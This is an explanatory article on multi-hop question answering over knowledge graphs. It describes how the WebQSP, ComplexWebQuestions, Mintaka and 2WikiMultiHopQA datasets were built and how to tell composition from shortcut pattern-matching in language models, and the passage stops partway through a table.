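# Multi-hop question answering over knowledge graphs as a test of whether language models reason: WebQSP, Mintaka and 2WikiMultiHopQA

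## What a multi-hop question is, and how reasoning would differ from pattern-matching

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that require more than one fact. "Who distributed La La Land?" requires one fact. "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land?" requires two, because the reader must identify the company and then find its founder. Researchers use large collections of such questions to test language models, the systems behind chatbots. Three widely used collections are WebQSP, Mintaka and 2WikiMultiHopQA, though many WebQSP questions and some of Mintaka's require only one fact. The facts are mostly simple ones about people, films and places, and the answers are short. A high score looks like evidence that a model can combine facts, which is a modest but real kind of reasoning.

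A model can also name the right founder without combining any facts. For this reason, many researchers doubt whether high-scoring models carry out the steps at all, as Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*. People usually call the alternative "pattern-matching", a term that covers at least four different processes.

### Knowledge graphs, Freebase and Wikidata

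Each of the three collections ties its questions to a knowledge graph: a database that stores facts as triples, each linking two entities by a named relation. A triple has the form (subject, relation, object). The La La Land question rests on two of them:

- (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment)
- (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger)

The example comes from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA. A knowledge graph is called a graph because its entities can be drawn as points and its relations as labelled arrows between them. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, warn that the definition remains contentious. Their own is broad enough to include general statements such as "all capitals are cities", but the narrower sense of a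 store of triples is enough for question answering. They also explain that when such a database lacks a fact, it usually just has no arrow for it. If the graph has no "founded by" arrow leaving Summit Entertainment, nobody can tell from the graph alone whether the founder is unknown or whether no contributor has entered the name yet.

WebQSP draws on Freebase, a public knowledge graph that Metaweb launched in 2007 and Google bought in 2010. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that Freebase held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities when Google made it read-only on 31 March 2015. In its *Announcement* (2014) of the closure, Google promised to keep the last copy of the data available. Researchers can therefore still run tests against Freebase, but its data stops in early 2015.

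Mintaka and 2WikiMultiHopQA draw on Wikidata, which Wikipedia's parent organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, has hosted since 2012. Volunteers edit it continually, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Its contents differ slightly in status from Freebase's because, as Pellissier Tanon and colleagues describe it, Wikidata records claims from sources, and these claims may contradict each other. For example, it can include two governments' conflicting versions of a disputed border. The triple about Summit's founder is also a claim that someone entered, and such claims are usually but not always true.

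### Hops, bridge entities and composition

A hop is one step from an entity to another along a relation. The step from La La Land to Summit Entertainment is one hop, and the step from Summit Entertainment to Bernd Eichinger is another. Summit Entertainment is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two hops. The question describes it ("the company that distributed La La Land") without naming it. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier dataset built on Wikipedia articles, uses the term in the same way. In its question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

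Mavi and colleagues call the term "hop" ambiguous, since in some datasets it means a move between documents and in others a move between paragraphs of one document. Even on a graph, the number of hops depends on how the database stores facts. Freebase records Barack Obama's presidency through an extra point in the graph, which links to the office, the start date and the end date. The path from Obama to the office therefore crosses two links, although most people would call it a single fact.

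Mavi and colleagues formally define a multi-hop question in terms of *C*, the set of all available pieces of information, which may be documents, sentences or triples. A question is multi-hop if some subset of *C* with more than one member entails the answer. The members of that subset, put in order, form a reasoning chain, and each step of the chain is a hop. A question can meet this definition even when a single piece of information is enough to answer it. For example, two triples can jointly entail that Eichinger is the answer while one sentence elsewhere ("Bernd Eichinger's company Summit, which distributed La La Land...") entails it alone. Mavi and colleagues tell dataset builders to watch for such sentences.

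So a question can have two hops in its structure without forcing anyone to take them. The process that the question is meant to call for is composition: finding the bridge entity from one fact and using it to look up the next. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write it as *g*(*f*(*x*)). Here *f* takes a film to its distributor and *g* takes a company to its founder:

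*g*(*f*(La La Land)) = *g*(Summit Entertainment) = Bernd Eichinger

A system can reach the answer "Bernd Eichinger" by computing *f*(*x*) and feeding the result to *g*, or by going straight from *x* to the answer. A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips a step the question was meant to require.

A model can do this composition in writing, by stating "Summit Entertainment" in a chain of thought before it answers, or internally with no written intermediate step, which is latent reasoning. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call the first explicit and the second implicit. A written step is easier to inspect, but it does not prove that the answer depended on it.

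### Four things "pattern-matching" can mean

A model may answer by recalling a stored link, a direct association it has learned between something in the question and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call this a subject-object shortcut. Their example is a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and her name appears near "United States" in many texts unrelated to the Olympics. La La Land and Bernd Eichinger are much less likely to appear together. But Ho and colleagues printed the La La Land question with its answer, so any model whose training text includes their paper could have learned the link directly.

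A model can *guess from answer type or frequency*, giving a common answer of the kind the wording calls for, with little regard to the film. Yang, Kassner and colleagues call this a relation-object shortcut. After "the country of", for example, "United States" is a good guess whatever came before. For La La Land, a model that named the most famous founder of a film company would probably not name Eichinger. Guessing works better when there are few possible answers or one of them dominates. It also works when the model is given a text that names only one person, because a question that begins with "who" then has only one candidate. Min and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, count such cases among the questions that are compositional in form but need only one hop.

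A model can sometimes answer a multi-hop question by finding one matching passage. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. A careful reader takes the year, 1947, from one fact and uses it to pick out the country from another. A model can ignore the Cold War, find the only fact that mentions a country gaining independence, and answer "India". Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. In the La La Land case, the model would find the only triple containing "founded by" and copy out the name. That fact is true and relevant, but the model would not have checked that it concerns the right company.

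A model may answer by *applying a learned template of steps*. From many questions of the form "the founder of the company that distributed X", it has learned to look up the distributor of X and then that company's founder. It applies the same routine to a film that did not appear in any of those questions. This is pattern-matching in the sense that the model recognises the form of the question and fills it in.

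There is a good case for calling that last process reasoning. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that formal logic is neutral about content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can infer that Gilfred is splonky without knowing what a squirgle is. The inference is valid because of its form, so a student who learns to make it has learned a template. The two-lookup routine also meets Mavi and colleagues' condition for multi-step reasoning, that each intermediate conclusion be a necessary premise for the next, because it cannot start its second lookup without Summit Entertainment.

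Shanahan is more cautious than this argument might suggest. He writes that we trust a theorem prover because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the structure of the inference. A language model that completes patterns offers no such guarantee, so he would want to find an equivalent mechanism inside it before fully trusting its arguments. That seems the right standard for trusting a model's proofs, but a demanding one for calling what it does "reasoning", since people also make mistakes when they reason. For questions about film companies, it is probably enough to ask whether the answer depended on both facts through the bridge entity.

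The boundary is not perfectly sharp, however. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers commonly discuss pattern-matching without defining it precisely, and they supply a definition. For example, a learner might see only complete questions with their answers, never the single facts. In these questions, "the company that distributed La La Land" and "the company that distributed film B" lead to the same answer whenever the rest of the question is the same, such as when it asks for the headquarters or the chief executive. Another question gives Eichinger as the founder of the company that distributed film B. The learner then swaps one phrase for the other and answers "Eichinger" for La La Land as well.

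Chang and colleagues treat two fragments as equivalent if they have led to the same answer in at least *k* shared contexts and to different answers in none. A higher *k* means stronger evidence. They define pattern-matching as what a learner can reach by starting from questions it has seen and repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments, and they call the set of questions it can reach this way the coverage of the data. Substitution alone gives no reason to expect a right answer to a question outside the coverage.

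This learner has neither a stored link between La La Land and Eichinger nor a general routine, but something in between. Arguably, by grouping together all the phrases that pick out Summit Entertainment, it has even acquired its own internal label for the bridge entity. Generalising beyond the coverage needs some other mechanism. One mechanism that Chang and colleagues propose is reusing the same operation at different positions in a problem, which is close to the template of steps.

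### Where the predictions part

The different processes give the same answer to the original question, so a tester has to change something to distinguish them. The table shows what each would do with the La La Land question under four conditions. In the first three, the model receives the two triples as evidence. In the last, it answers closed-book, from what it learned in training.

| Condition | Composition | Stored link | Guess from type or frequency | One matching passage |
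|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second fact now gives Maria Keller as Summit's founder | Keller | Eichinger | Same guess as before | Keller |
| Invented names replace all three real ones | The new founder | Fails | Fails, unless the evidence names only one person | The new founder |
| The first fact (the distributor) is missing | No answer | Eichinger | Same guess as before | Eichinger |
| The model does not know one of the two hops | Fails | Can still succeed | Can still succeed | Does not apply |

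A template of steps would behave like composition in every row, which is a practical reason for counting it as reasoning.

No single condition separates composition from all three shortcuts. Changing the second fact exposes a stored link between film and founder, because that link does not change with it. The same holds when an engineer edits the fact inside the model instead of in the evidence. Yang, Kassner and colleagues observe that if a model has learned the combined fact separately, correcting the single fact will not change the combined one. But a model that only matches the words "founded by" will output Maria Keller, just as a model that composes will. The tester can catch this shortcut by changing the first fact, so that La La Land has a different distributor, and including the founders of both companies in the evidence. A model that attends only to founders then has two candidates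 and no basis for choosing between them.

Replacing the names with invented ones applies Shanahan's point about squirgles. If the evidence gives an invented film an invented distributor, and that distributor an invented founder, the inference is as good as it was with the original names, so a model that combines the two facts should be just as accurate. A model can't answer from memory, because no training text links the new names. It can still answer by matching a single passage, though, because the relation "founded by" is unchanged.

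Testing a model by removing the first fact has the opposite strengths. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a model which connects its facts must change its behaviour when one is removed, whereas a model that doesn't connect them will behave as before. Without the distributor, nothing in the evidence links La La Land to Summit Entertainment, so the model should answer that the evidence does not settle the question. But many models have memorised who distributed La La Land, and such a model can still reach "Eichinger" by combining the remembered fact with the one in the evidence. Removing the fact and also using invented names prevents this.

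Asking about each hop separately needs no evidence. The tester asks the model three questions: who distributed La La Land, who founded Summit Entertainment, and who founded the company that distributed La La Land. If the model answers the third correctly but gets one of the others wrong, it probably used a stored link or made a lucky guess, although a badly worded single question can produce the same result. The reverse also occurs, when a model knows the distributor and the founder but misses the combined question. Khandelwal and Pavlick stress that being able to compute *f*(*x*) and *g*(*z*) does not entail being able to compute *g*(*f*(*x*)). In this case composition has failed, and the tester also learns that the model had no working shortcut to the answer.

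## How WebQSP, Mintaka and 2WikiMultiHopQA were made

A tester must know which facts a question depends on before changing the second one or asking about each hop separately. 2WikiMultiHopQA includes those facts with every question. WebQSP includes database queries from which a tester can work them out. Mintaka provides only the question, the answer and links from both to Wikidata. The sets also differ in who worded the questions and whether they give the model text to read. The most important difference for judging a score is how many of the questions are multi-hop.

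### WebQSP

The questions in WebQSP come from an earlier collection called WebQuestions. Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, built it to train a semantic parser, which translates a question into a formal query. They wanted questions that nobody had written with Freebase in mind, so they collected them from Google Suggest, the service that completes what people type into the search box. Their program started with "Where was Barack Obama born?" and deleted the name, the words before it, or the words after it. For each gap, Google Suggest returned five candidate questions. The program repeated the process with each candidate and stopped after visiting a million questions. Every question had to begin with a word such as "who" or "where" and contain exactly one entity.

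The team sent 100,000 of these questions, chosen at random, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid three cents per question. Workers picked the answer from the Freebase page of the entity in the question, or marked the question as unanswerable. At least two workers gave the same response to 6,642 questions, and the published set has 5,810.

This procedure largely determined how many hops the questions would have, because the answer had to appear on the page of the one entity named in the question. The question about the founder of La La Land's distributor would probably have failed, because a worker might have found the distributor on the film's page, but not the distributor's founder.

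Three years later, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, labelled the whole collection again, and the result is WebQSP. The crowd workers had supplied only answers. Yih and colleagues wanted a query that computes the answer, written in SPARQL, the standard language for querying graph databases. Writing SPARQL by hand is slow even for experts, so they built a form that breaks the job into three choices. For the question "who voiced meg on family guy?", an annotator would proceed like this:

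1. Pick the entity from which the search should start. The form offers Meg Griffin and Family Guy, and the annotator picks Meg.
2. Pick the relations that lead from Meg to the answer. They run from Meg to her appearance in a television programme, and from that appearance to the actor.
3. Add any further conditions. Here the series must be Family Guy and the type of performance must be voice.

The software turned these choices into a query, which the team ran on the last published copy of Freebase, dated 9 August 2015, to get the gold answers. About 3% of the questions were too complicated for the form, so the team edited those queries by hand. In a trial on 50 questions, an expert took 21 seconds per question to label queries this way and 82 seconds to collect the answers from the Freebase website. Labeling queries was probably faster in part because even a simple question can have many answers,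 which a query gathers automatically.

Five annotators who knew Freebase's design wrote complete queries for 4,737 of the 5,810 questions. They did not complete queries for the other 1,073, some because the question was unclear ("where did romans go?") and some because Freebase was not a suitable source for the answer ("where to watch tv online for free in canada?"). WebQSP keeps the original split, with 3,098 questions for training and 1,639 for testing.

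WebQSP is not very multi-hop, although it appears regularly in papers on multi-hop reasoning. Yih and colleagues call many of the questions "simple" and give no count of one-hop and two-hop questions. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to search Freebase step by step in *GraphWalker*, write that a WebQSP question typically requires a single fact.

A count of two-hop questions would also depend on how Freebase stores facts. The path from Meg Griffin to the actor crosses two links, but the point in the middle is only a record of a television appearance, like the extra point for Obama's presidency. It has no name that a model could state as an intermediate answer, and Berant and colleagues treated such pairs of links as a single relation. To find the questions in WebQSP that truly take two hops, a tester therefore has to go through the queries and separate the paths that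 pass through a real entity from those that pass through a record of an event. A published figure for "two-hop WebQSP questions" is of little use unless the paths were separated in this way.

### ComplexWebQuestions, the harder set built from WebQSP

Researchers who test on WebQSP usually also report a score on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that used one or both sets to test knowledge-graph retrieval-augmented generation (KG-RAG), in which a system fetches facts from a graph and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

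Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, made CWQ from the questions and queries in WebQSP, which they describe as "broad but simple". They used a program to make the queries more complex in four ways, two of which account for 45% of the set each.

The first is composition. The program takes the entity that the original question named and replaces it with a description. A question about where a particular river ends becomes "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" In the query, the river's name turns into an unknown *y*, and the program adds a triple that picks out that river and nothing else. With the relation names simplified, the new query looks like this:

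(*y*, originates in, Shannon Pot)
(*y*, ends at, *x*)

The river is now a bridge entity, and the task is to find *x*.

The other common method, conjunction, narrows down a list of answers. For example, the WebQSP question "What movies have robert pattinson starred in?" has many answers. The program searches Freebase for a fact that is true of only some of those films, such as having Erwin Stoff as producer, and adds it to the query. The remaining tenth of CWQ questions narrow a list by a number, for example by asking for the school with the latest founding date.

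The program then turned the new queries into English using 687 templates that Talmor and Berant wrote by hand, covering 462 Freebase relations. The results were understandable but clumsy, such as "What movies have robert pattinson starred in and that was produced by Erwin Stoff?" A crowd worker rewrote this as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?", and one or two others checked the new version. Workers earned a bonus for changing the original wording a lot. The 200 workers shortened the questions from an average of 16 words to about 13, at an average cost of 11 cents a question.

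CWQ has 34,689 questions, of which about 80% are for training, 10% for development (tuning a system before the final test) and 10% for testing. The test set that later papers use has 3,531 questions. Talmor and Berant give the shares by type of question but not by length of path. Every question adds at least one condition to a WebQSP question, so nearly all need two or more facts. But only the composition questions, 45% of the set, gain a bridge entity from the added condition. In the Pattinson question, both facts are about the film. A model can answer it by listing Pattinson's films and checking who produced each one, without using one answer to look up the next. An overall CWQ score therefore does not separate composition from filtering.

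The automatic step also produces questions that no one would ask. One example is which amusement park to visit with a single day in Bangkok, given that the park must be the one that opened earliest. Talmor and Berant concede that the distribution of questions is artificial. Because each CWQ query contains a WebQSP query, mistakes in WebQSP can also carry over to CWQ.

Talmor and Berant made CWQ to test whether a system that searches the web does better if it first splits a hard question into simple ones, not to test graph search. Their system did not use the SPARQL queries, and they released the web snippets it had collected along with the questions. Later researchers went back to the queries and to Freebase, which is why CWQ and WebQSP are now used together.

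### Mintaka

Generating questions with a program can guarantee that they have two hops, but it makes the wording worse, as the Bangkok question shows. For *Mintaka*, Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022) at Amazon instead asked people to write complex questions from scratch.

For Mintaka, Sen and colleagues chose eight topics (movies, music, sports, books, geography, politics, video games and history) and eight kinds of complex question, including counts, comparisons and multi-hop questions. In each task, a Mechanical Turk worker received one topic and one kind, wrote five questions with answers, and earned $1.25. Workers could use any source, whereas those who wrote questions for HotpotQA, an earlier Wikipedia dataset, were each given two passages to write about. In all, 516 people completed 3,503 tasks. For each topic, Sen and colleagues kept 250 questions of each kind and 500 for which workers could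 ask anything, for a total of 2,500 per topic and 20,000 overall.

One of the multi-hop questions is "Who was the quarterback of the team that won Super Bowl 50?", with the answer Peyton Manning. The bridge entity is the team, the Denver Broncos. The Broncos have had many quarterbacks, but the question doesn't state that the answer must be the one who played in that game. Readers assume this condition, but a query over Wikidata would have to include it.

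Other workers then linked the answers to Wikidata. Each saw a question and its answer, highlighted the entities in the answer and searched for their Wikidata pages. Two workers agreed on 82% of the answer entities. Adding a third worker raised agreement to 97%, and Sen and colleagues checked the rest themselves. Linking the entities in the questions was harder, because people disagree about what to mark. In "Who is the president of the United States?", the entity could be the country, the office or both. So the team used language software to propose the phrases, and workers confirmed or corrected them and found the matching pages.

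Professional translators put every question into eight other languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish, for a total of 180,000. The English questions are split randomly into 14,000 for training, 2,000 for development and 4,000 for testing. Every language has the same questions, so a tester can compare a model's Hindi score with its English one. But the content is American in all nine languages because all the writers lived in the United States. Of the 20,000 questions, 1,495 mention the United States and 345 the Super Bowl, so a low Hindi score may partly reflect how little Hindi text there is about American football.

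Mintaka has no queries or supporting facts that show how to get from a question to its answer, and Sen and colleagues do not guarantee that Wikidata contains the information needed to answer every question. They could only check whether some path connects an entity in the question to the answer. Among questions with linked entities, such a path exists within one hop for 62% and within two hops for 97%.

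Sen and colleagues present these figures as an upper limit on how many questions a system could answer by following links. Some of the 62% of Mintaka questions that count as one hop require more than one link. "Which movie was directed by Denis Villeneuve and stars Timothee Chalamet?" counts as one hop because the answer, Dune, is one link away from its director, but answering it requires both conditions. A short path may also be unrelated to the question. If Wikidata listed Manning among the participants in Super Bowl 50, the quarterback question would count as one hop, although that link alone would not distinguish him from the other players.

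The kind of question workers were asked to write is a better guide to the number of hops. Only 250 questions in each topic, or 2,000 of the 20,000, are what Sen and colleagues call multi-hop. Most of the others also need more than one fact, as with the Villeneuve question or a comparison of two mountains' heights. The 4,000 unrestricted questions are mostly simple, such as where Michael Phelps was born. For testing composition, the score on the multi-hop questions is therefore more useful than the score on all of Mintaka, which measures something broader.

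### 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho and colleagues wanted 2WikiMultiHopQA to be large and to guarantee that each question needs more than one paragraph to answer. They took facts from Wikidata and text from Wikipedia, using copies of both from around the start of 2020, and worded the questions using templates. For each of almost six million entities, they used only the summary at the start of its Wikipedia article.

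Take the question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" To make a question like this, the program picks an entity at random, here the 7th Earl. It lists what Wikidata holds about him and keeps the relations on a fixed list, such as "father". It then does the same for each entity it has reached. The result is a chain of two triples:

(John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter)
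(John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, father, John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter)

Next, the program compares the chain with the Wikipedia summaries and discards it unless it passes several checks:

- The first summary must mention the bridge entity. The 7th Earl's summary names the 6th Earl as one of his parents.
- The second summary must mention the answer. The 6th Earl's summary gives the 5th Earl as his father.
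- The first summary must not mention the answer. If the 7th Earl's summary named his grandfather, a reader could stop there.

The last check is part of what Ho and colleagues call the two-hop requirements. It rules out the most obvious way to answer from a single paragraph, but a model might still find the answer in the second paragraph without using the first.

If the chain passes, the program chooses a template and fills in the name. For the Earl, the template is simply "Who is the #relation of #name?", and the relation comes from a logical rule:

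father(*a*, *b*) ∧ father(*b*, *c*) ⇒ paternal grandfather(*a*, *c*)

If *b* is the father of *a* and *c* is the father of *b*, then *c* is the paternal grandfather of *a*. This is one of 28 rules. Ho and colleagues started from the output of AMIE, a program that finds regularities in knowledge graphs, and checked each rule by hand. Twenty-four concern family relations and four concern doctoral students and their advisers. The rules allow short, ordinary questions whose wording doesn't show that answering them takes two steps.

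Many plausible rules failed the checks on the text. For example, one can usually infer a person's nationality from their place of birth and the country it is in, but the summary of their article tends to state it anyway, so no second step is necessary. Other rules have exceptions, so the program looked up each inferred fact in Wikidata before using it. A student has normally studied at the university that employs their adviser, but the adviser may have worked at several.

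Where no rule applies, the template states both relations, as in the La La Land question. These compositional questions use 799 templates, which combine 13 possible first relations with 22 possible second ones. The rest of the questions compare either two named entities or, for example, the directors of two films. Each film comparison involves two bridge entities and four facts. In total, about 70% of the questions involve a bridge entity, and the other 30% compare two facts directly.

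Finally, the team assembled ten paragraphs for the model to search through for each question. They retrieved the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs whose wording was most similar to the question. From these they chose distractors, paragraphs that look relevant but do not contain the reasoning path, and matched them to the type of entity in the correct paragraphs. A question about an earl, for example, comes with paragraphs about other people. The program then shuffled the distractors with the correct paragraphs. Most questions have two correct paragraphs and eight distractors, while the film comparisons have four correct paragraphs and six distractors.

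Each question also comes with supporting sentences and evidence triples, in this case the two "father" triples above. Ho and colleagues ask a model to produce both along with the answer. A model that names the 5th Earl but cannot identify the 6th as the connecting link loses credit on the triples. Most published scores cover only the answer, so they leave out the part of the dataset that tests reasoning most directly.

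2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 questions, with 167,454 for training and 12,576 each for development and testing. Ho and colleagues put every question that a single-hop model could solve into the training set, so the test questions are harder than average.

2WikiMultiHopQA is a reading task. Its builders used a knowledge graph to find the questions and answers, but in the standard form of the test a model is given only a question and ten paragraphs, which contain the answer unless it is "yes" or "no". WebQSP and Mintaka supply nothing to read, so a tester decides whether to connect the model to a graph, give it documents or let it answer from memory. Sen and colleagues tried all three when they first tested Mintaka. The same model can score 60% on both Mintaka and 2WikiMultiHopQA for different reasons, since it may fail a Mintaka question only because it lacked a fact.

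However, the paragraphs do not always match the graph, because the program checked only whether a name appears in the text. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but her summary mentions him only in the name of the foundation she heads, so a reader cannot infer the marriage. Ho and colleagues found such mismatches in 8 of the 100 questions they examined.

### What the choices gain and cost

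| | WebQSP | CWQ | Mintaka | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source graph | Freebase | Freebase | Wikidata | Wikidata, matched with Wikipedia text |
| Origin of the questions | Google search suggestions | WebQSP questions, extended by a program and reworded by crowd workers | Crowd workers writing freely | Templates filled from the graph |
| Size | 4,737 | 34,689 | 20,000, in nine languages | 192,606 |
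| Test questions | 1,639 | 3,531 | 4,000 per language | 12,576 |
| Hops | Mostly one fact, sometimes stored as two links | Two or more facts; a new bridge entity in about 45% | Mixed; 10% written as multi-hop | Two or more facts; a bridge entity in about 70% |
| Recorded path | SPARQL query | SPARQL query | None | Evidence triples and supporting sentences |
| Evidence supplied | None | Web snippets, which graph-based tests ignore | None | Ten paragraphs |
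| Answer form | One or more entities or values | One or more entities or values; 2.3 on average | Entity, yes/no, number, date or, rarely, other text | A phrase from the paragraphs, or yes/no |

Sen and colleagues tested whether free writing had made Mintaka's questions more natural. They showed crowd workers sets of five questions, one from each of five datasets, and asked them to rank the questions from least to most natural. The other four datasets were CWQ and KQA Pro, whose questions both began as program output; DROP, whose writers worked from a given Wikipedia passage; and ComplexQuestions, which comes from search logs. They sampled 500 questions from each dataset and grouped them by length, so that workers compared questions of similar length. Mintaka ranked highest on average, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

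The result supports the claim that Mintaka's questions sound better than CWQ's. It is weaker evidence that people would really ask them. The ComplexQuestions entries were real searches, and some ranked low because people type ungrammatically, as in "when did miami dolphins win super bowl?" Mintaka's writers were paid to produce, for example, a comparison about sports. The judges came from the same marketplace as the writers, and the comparison included neither WebQSP nor 2WikiMultiHopQA. Given its origin, WebQSP is probably closest to what people type into a search engine, which is also why it has so few hops, because most people who search want one fact.

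Template questions sound less natural, but they let Ho and colleagues discard any question with two possible answers, such as one asking for the director of a film that had two, and produce almost ten times as many questions as Mintaka has. However, the training and test questions come from the same templates, so a model trained on the 167,454 training questions can learn the question forms before the test. Its test score then reflects its ability to apply a known routine to new names more than its ability to work out the steps of an unfamiliar question.

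The recorded path matters most to someone who wants to examine reasoning rather than only count right answers. With the evidence triples for the Earl of Exeter, a tester can replace the 6th Earl's father with someone else and know what the new answer should be. The tester can do the same with a WebQSP query, after some work, and can also rerun the query when the data change. Yih and colleagues give the example "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?", where new facts might change the answer but not the query. Freebase no longer changes, so in practice this helps only someone who translates the queries to a graph that is still updated. For Mintaka, a tester would have to reconstruct the path for each question by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred questions but laborious for 4,000.

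Stored labels can also make a test easier than it looks. Following earlier work, Xu and colleagues start their system from the entity that annotators marked in each WebQSP or CWQ question. For the Family Guy question, the system starts at Meg Griffin and does not have to identify "meg". Using the marked entities makes systems easier to compare, but a system that has to find its own starting point may well score lower on the same questions.

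## Lists, yes/no questions, comparisons and chains

Two questions with the same number of hops can require different operations, and one can be much easier to guess than the other. "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" and "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" each rest on two facts. Guessing will almost never produce the grandfather's name, but it will answer the second question correctly half the time. An overall score combines both types, so interpreting it requires knowing which types of question the dataset contains, in what proportions, and how much guessing could score on each.

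### Mintaka's nine types

Each of Mintaka's eight complex question types makes up 10% of the dataset. The other 20% are unrestricted questions, which Sen and colleagues call "generic". The table's last column gives the expected score of a model that understands the question but knows no relevant facts.

| Type | Example | Operation | Is following relations enough? | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
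| Generic | Where was Michael Phelps born? | Usually one lookup | Usually | Near 0 |
| Multi-hop | Who was the quarterback of the team that won Super Bowl 50? | Find the team, then its quarterback | Usually | Near 0 |
| Intersection | Which movie was directed by Denis Villeneuve and stars Timothee Chalamet? | Find two lists and keep what they share | Yes, if the system can overlap two lists | Near 0 |
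| Difference | Which Mario Kart game did Yoshi not appear in? | List the games and remove those with Yoshi | No, needs negation | Near 0 |
| Superlative | Who was the youngest tribute in the Hunger Games? | List the tributes, compare ages, take the lowest | No, needs sorting | Near 0 |
| Ordinal | Who was the last Ptolemaic ruler of Egypt? | List the rulers, sort them, take one position | No, needs sorting | Near 0 |
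| Count | How many astronauts have been elected to Congress? | List the astronauts and count them | No, needs counting | Low; small numbers are the best guess |
| Comparative | Is Mont Blanc taller than Mount Rainier? | Look up two heights and compare them | No, needs a comparison | 50% |
| Yes/no | Has Lady Gaga ever made a song with Ariana Grande? | Check whether a fact holds | Only to confirm a "yes" | 50% |

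Guessing fails on most question types because the answers vary widely. The most common answer entity in Mintaka, California, appears as an answer 102 times, so a model that always answered "California" would score about 0.5%. Partial knowledge helps more, because a model that knows which games belong to the Mario Kart series, but not who appears in them, can pick one of those games at random.

Sen and colleagues show the limits of following relations with the question "What is the second Marvel Cinematic Universe movie chronologically?" They gave it to three kinds of system:

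- T5, a language model that they had trained on Mintaka and that answered from memory, gave "Thor: The Dark World", which is a Marvel film but not the second.
- DPR, which searches Wikipedia for passages and extracts an answer from them, gave "Iron Man". It had found no passage stating which film came second.
- Rigel, which follows relations in Wikidata, went from the Marvel Cinematic Universe to all of its films.

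Rigel had found the right list but could not sort or filter it. To answer the question, it would have had to look up a date for each film, sort the films by date and take the second. "Chronologically" is also ambiguous, since the order of release may differ from the order of events in the stories.

DPR could answer ordinal and superlative questions when a passage already stated the result. For example, it answered "2003" when asked when Roger Federer won his first Grand Slam, because a passage stated that he won it at Wimbledon that year. A language model can likewise answer from memory, so these questions test sorting only if the result did not appear in its training data. Articles about rivers or athletes often state such results.

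Difference questions raise another problem, because a link missing from the graph may only mean that nobody has entered the fact. To find the Mario Kart game without Yoshi, a system removes every game that the graph links to Yoshi, so it has to assume that Wikidata's lists of Mario Kart characters are complete. It needs the same kind of assumption to answer "no" to a yes/no question.

The same type name can mean different things in different datasets. *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (2021), which breaks ComplexWebQuestions into simpler sub-questions, describes that dataset's "comparative" questions as ones that filter by a numerical condition, such as "greater than X". Guessing would score close to zero on these, compared with 50% on Mintaka's comparative questions.

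### Finding one member of a list or all of them

The WebQSP question "What movies have robert pattinson starred in?" has many correct answers. If a metric checks only the model's top answer, one correct film is enough for full credit, but naming every film is much harder. If a model has an independent 90% chance of recalling each of 20 films, it is practically certain to name at least one, but it will name all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

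Several of Mintaka's question types involve answering a list question. For superlatives, *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* describes one sub-question that produces the candidates and another that attaches a number or date to each. Missing items affect these types differently. A superlative answer is still correct as long as the list includes the winner. An ordinal answer can change if the list lacks an item that comes earlier in the order, and a count is wrong if even one item is missing.

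A model can remember a total without being able to list the items counted, so counting is not a strict test of whether it can find everything. Sen and colleagues give the example "How many cities have hosted a Summer Olympics?", with the answer 23. Mintaka's workers had to name only five of the cities, so the dataset may lack the complete list needed to check whether a model can name them all.

The list questions in Mintaka and WebQSP are also far from the hardest. Questions in *MoNaCo* (2025) require evidence from 43.3 Wikipedia pages on average, more than three times as many as in any other benchmark in its comparison, which included Mintaka and two list-question benchmarks, QUEST and QAMPARI. A sample of 200 MoNaCo questions needed an average of 5.1 reasoning steps, compared with 3.2 for the next highest benchmark. A model that does well on Mintaka may therefore still be poor at exhaustive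 searches.

### The four types in 2WikiMultiHopQA

2WikiMultiHopQA has no count or list questions, because Ho and colleagues kept only questions with a single answer. Its four question types each require following a chain, comparing two values, or both.

| Type | Example | Operation | Share of all questions | Share of test questions | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
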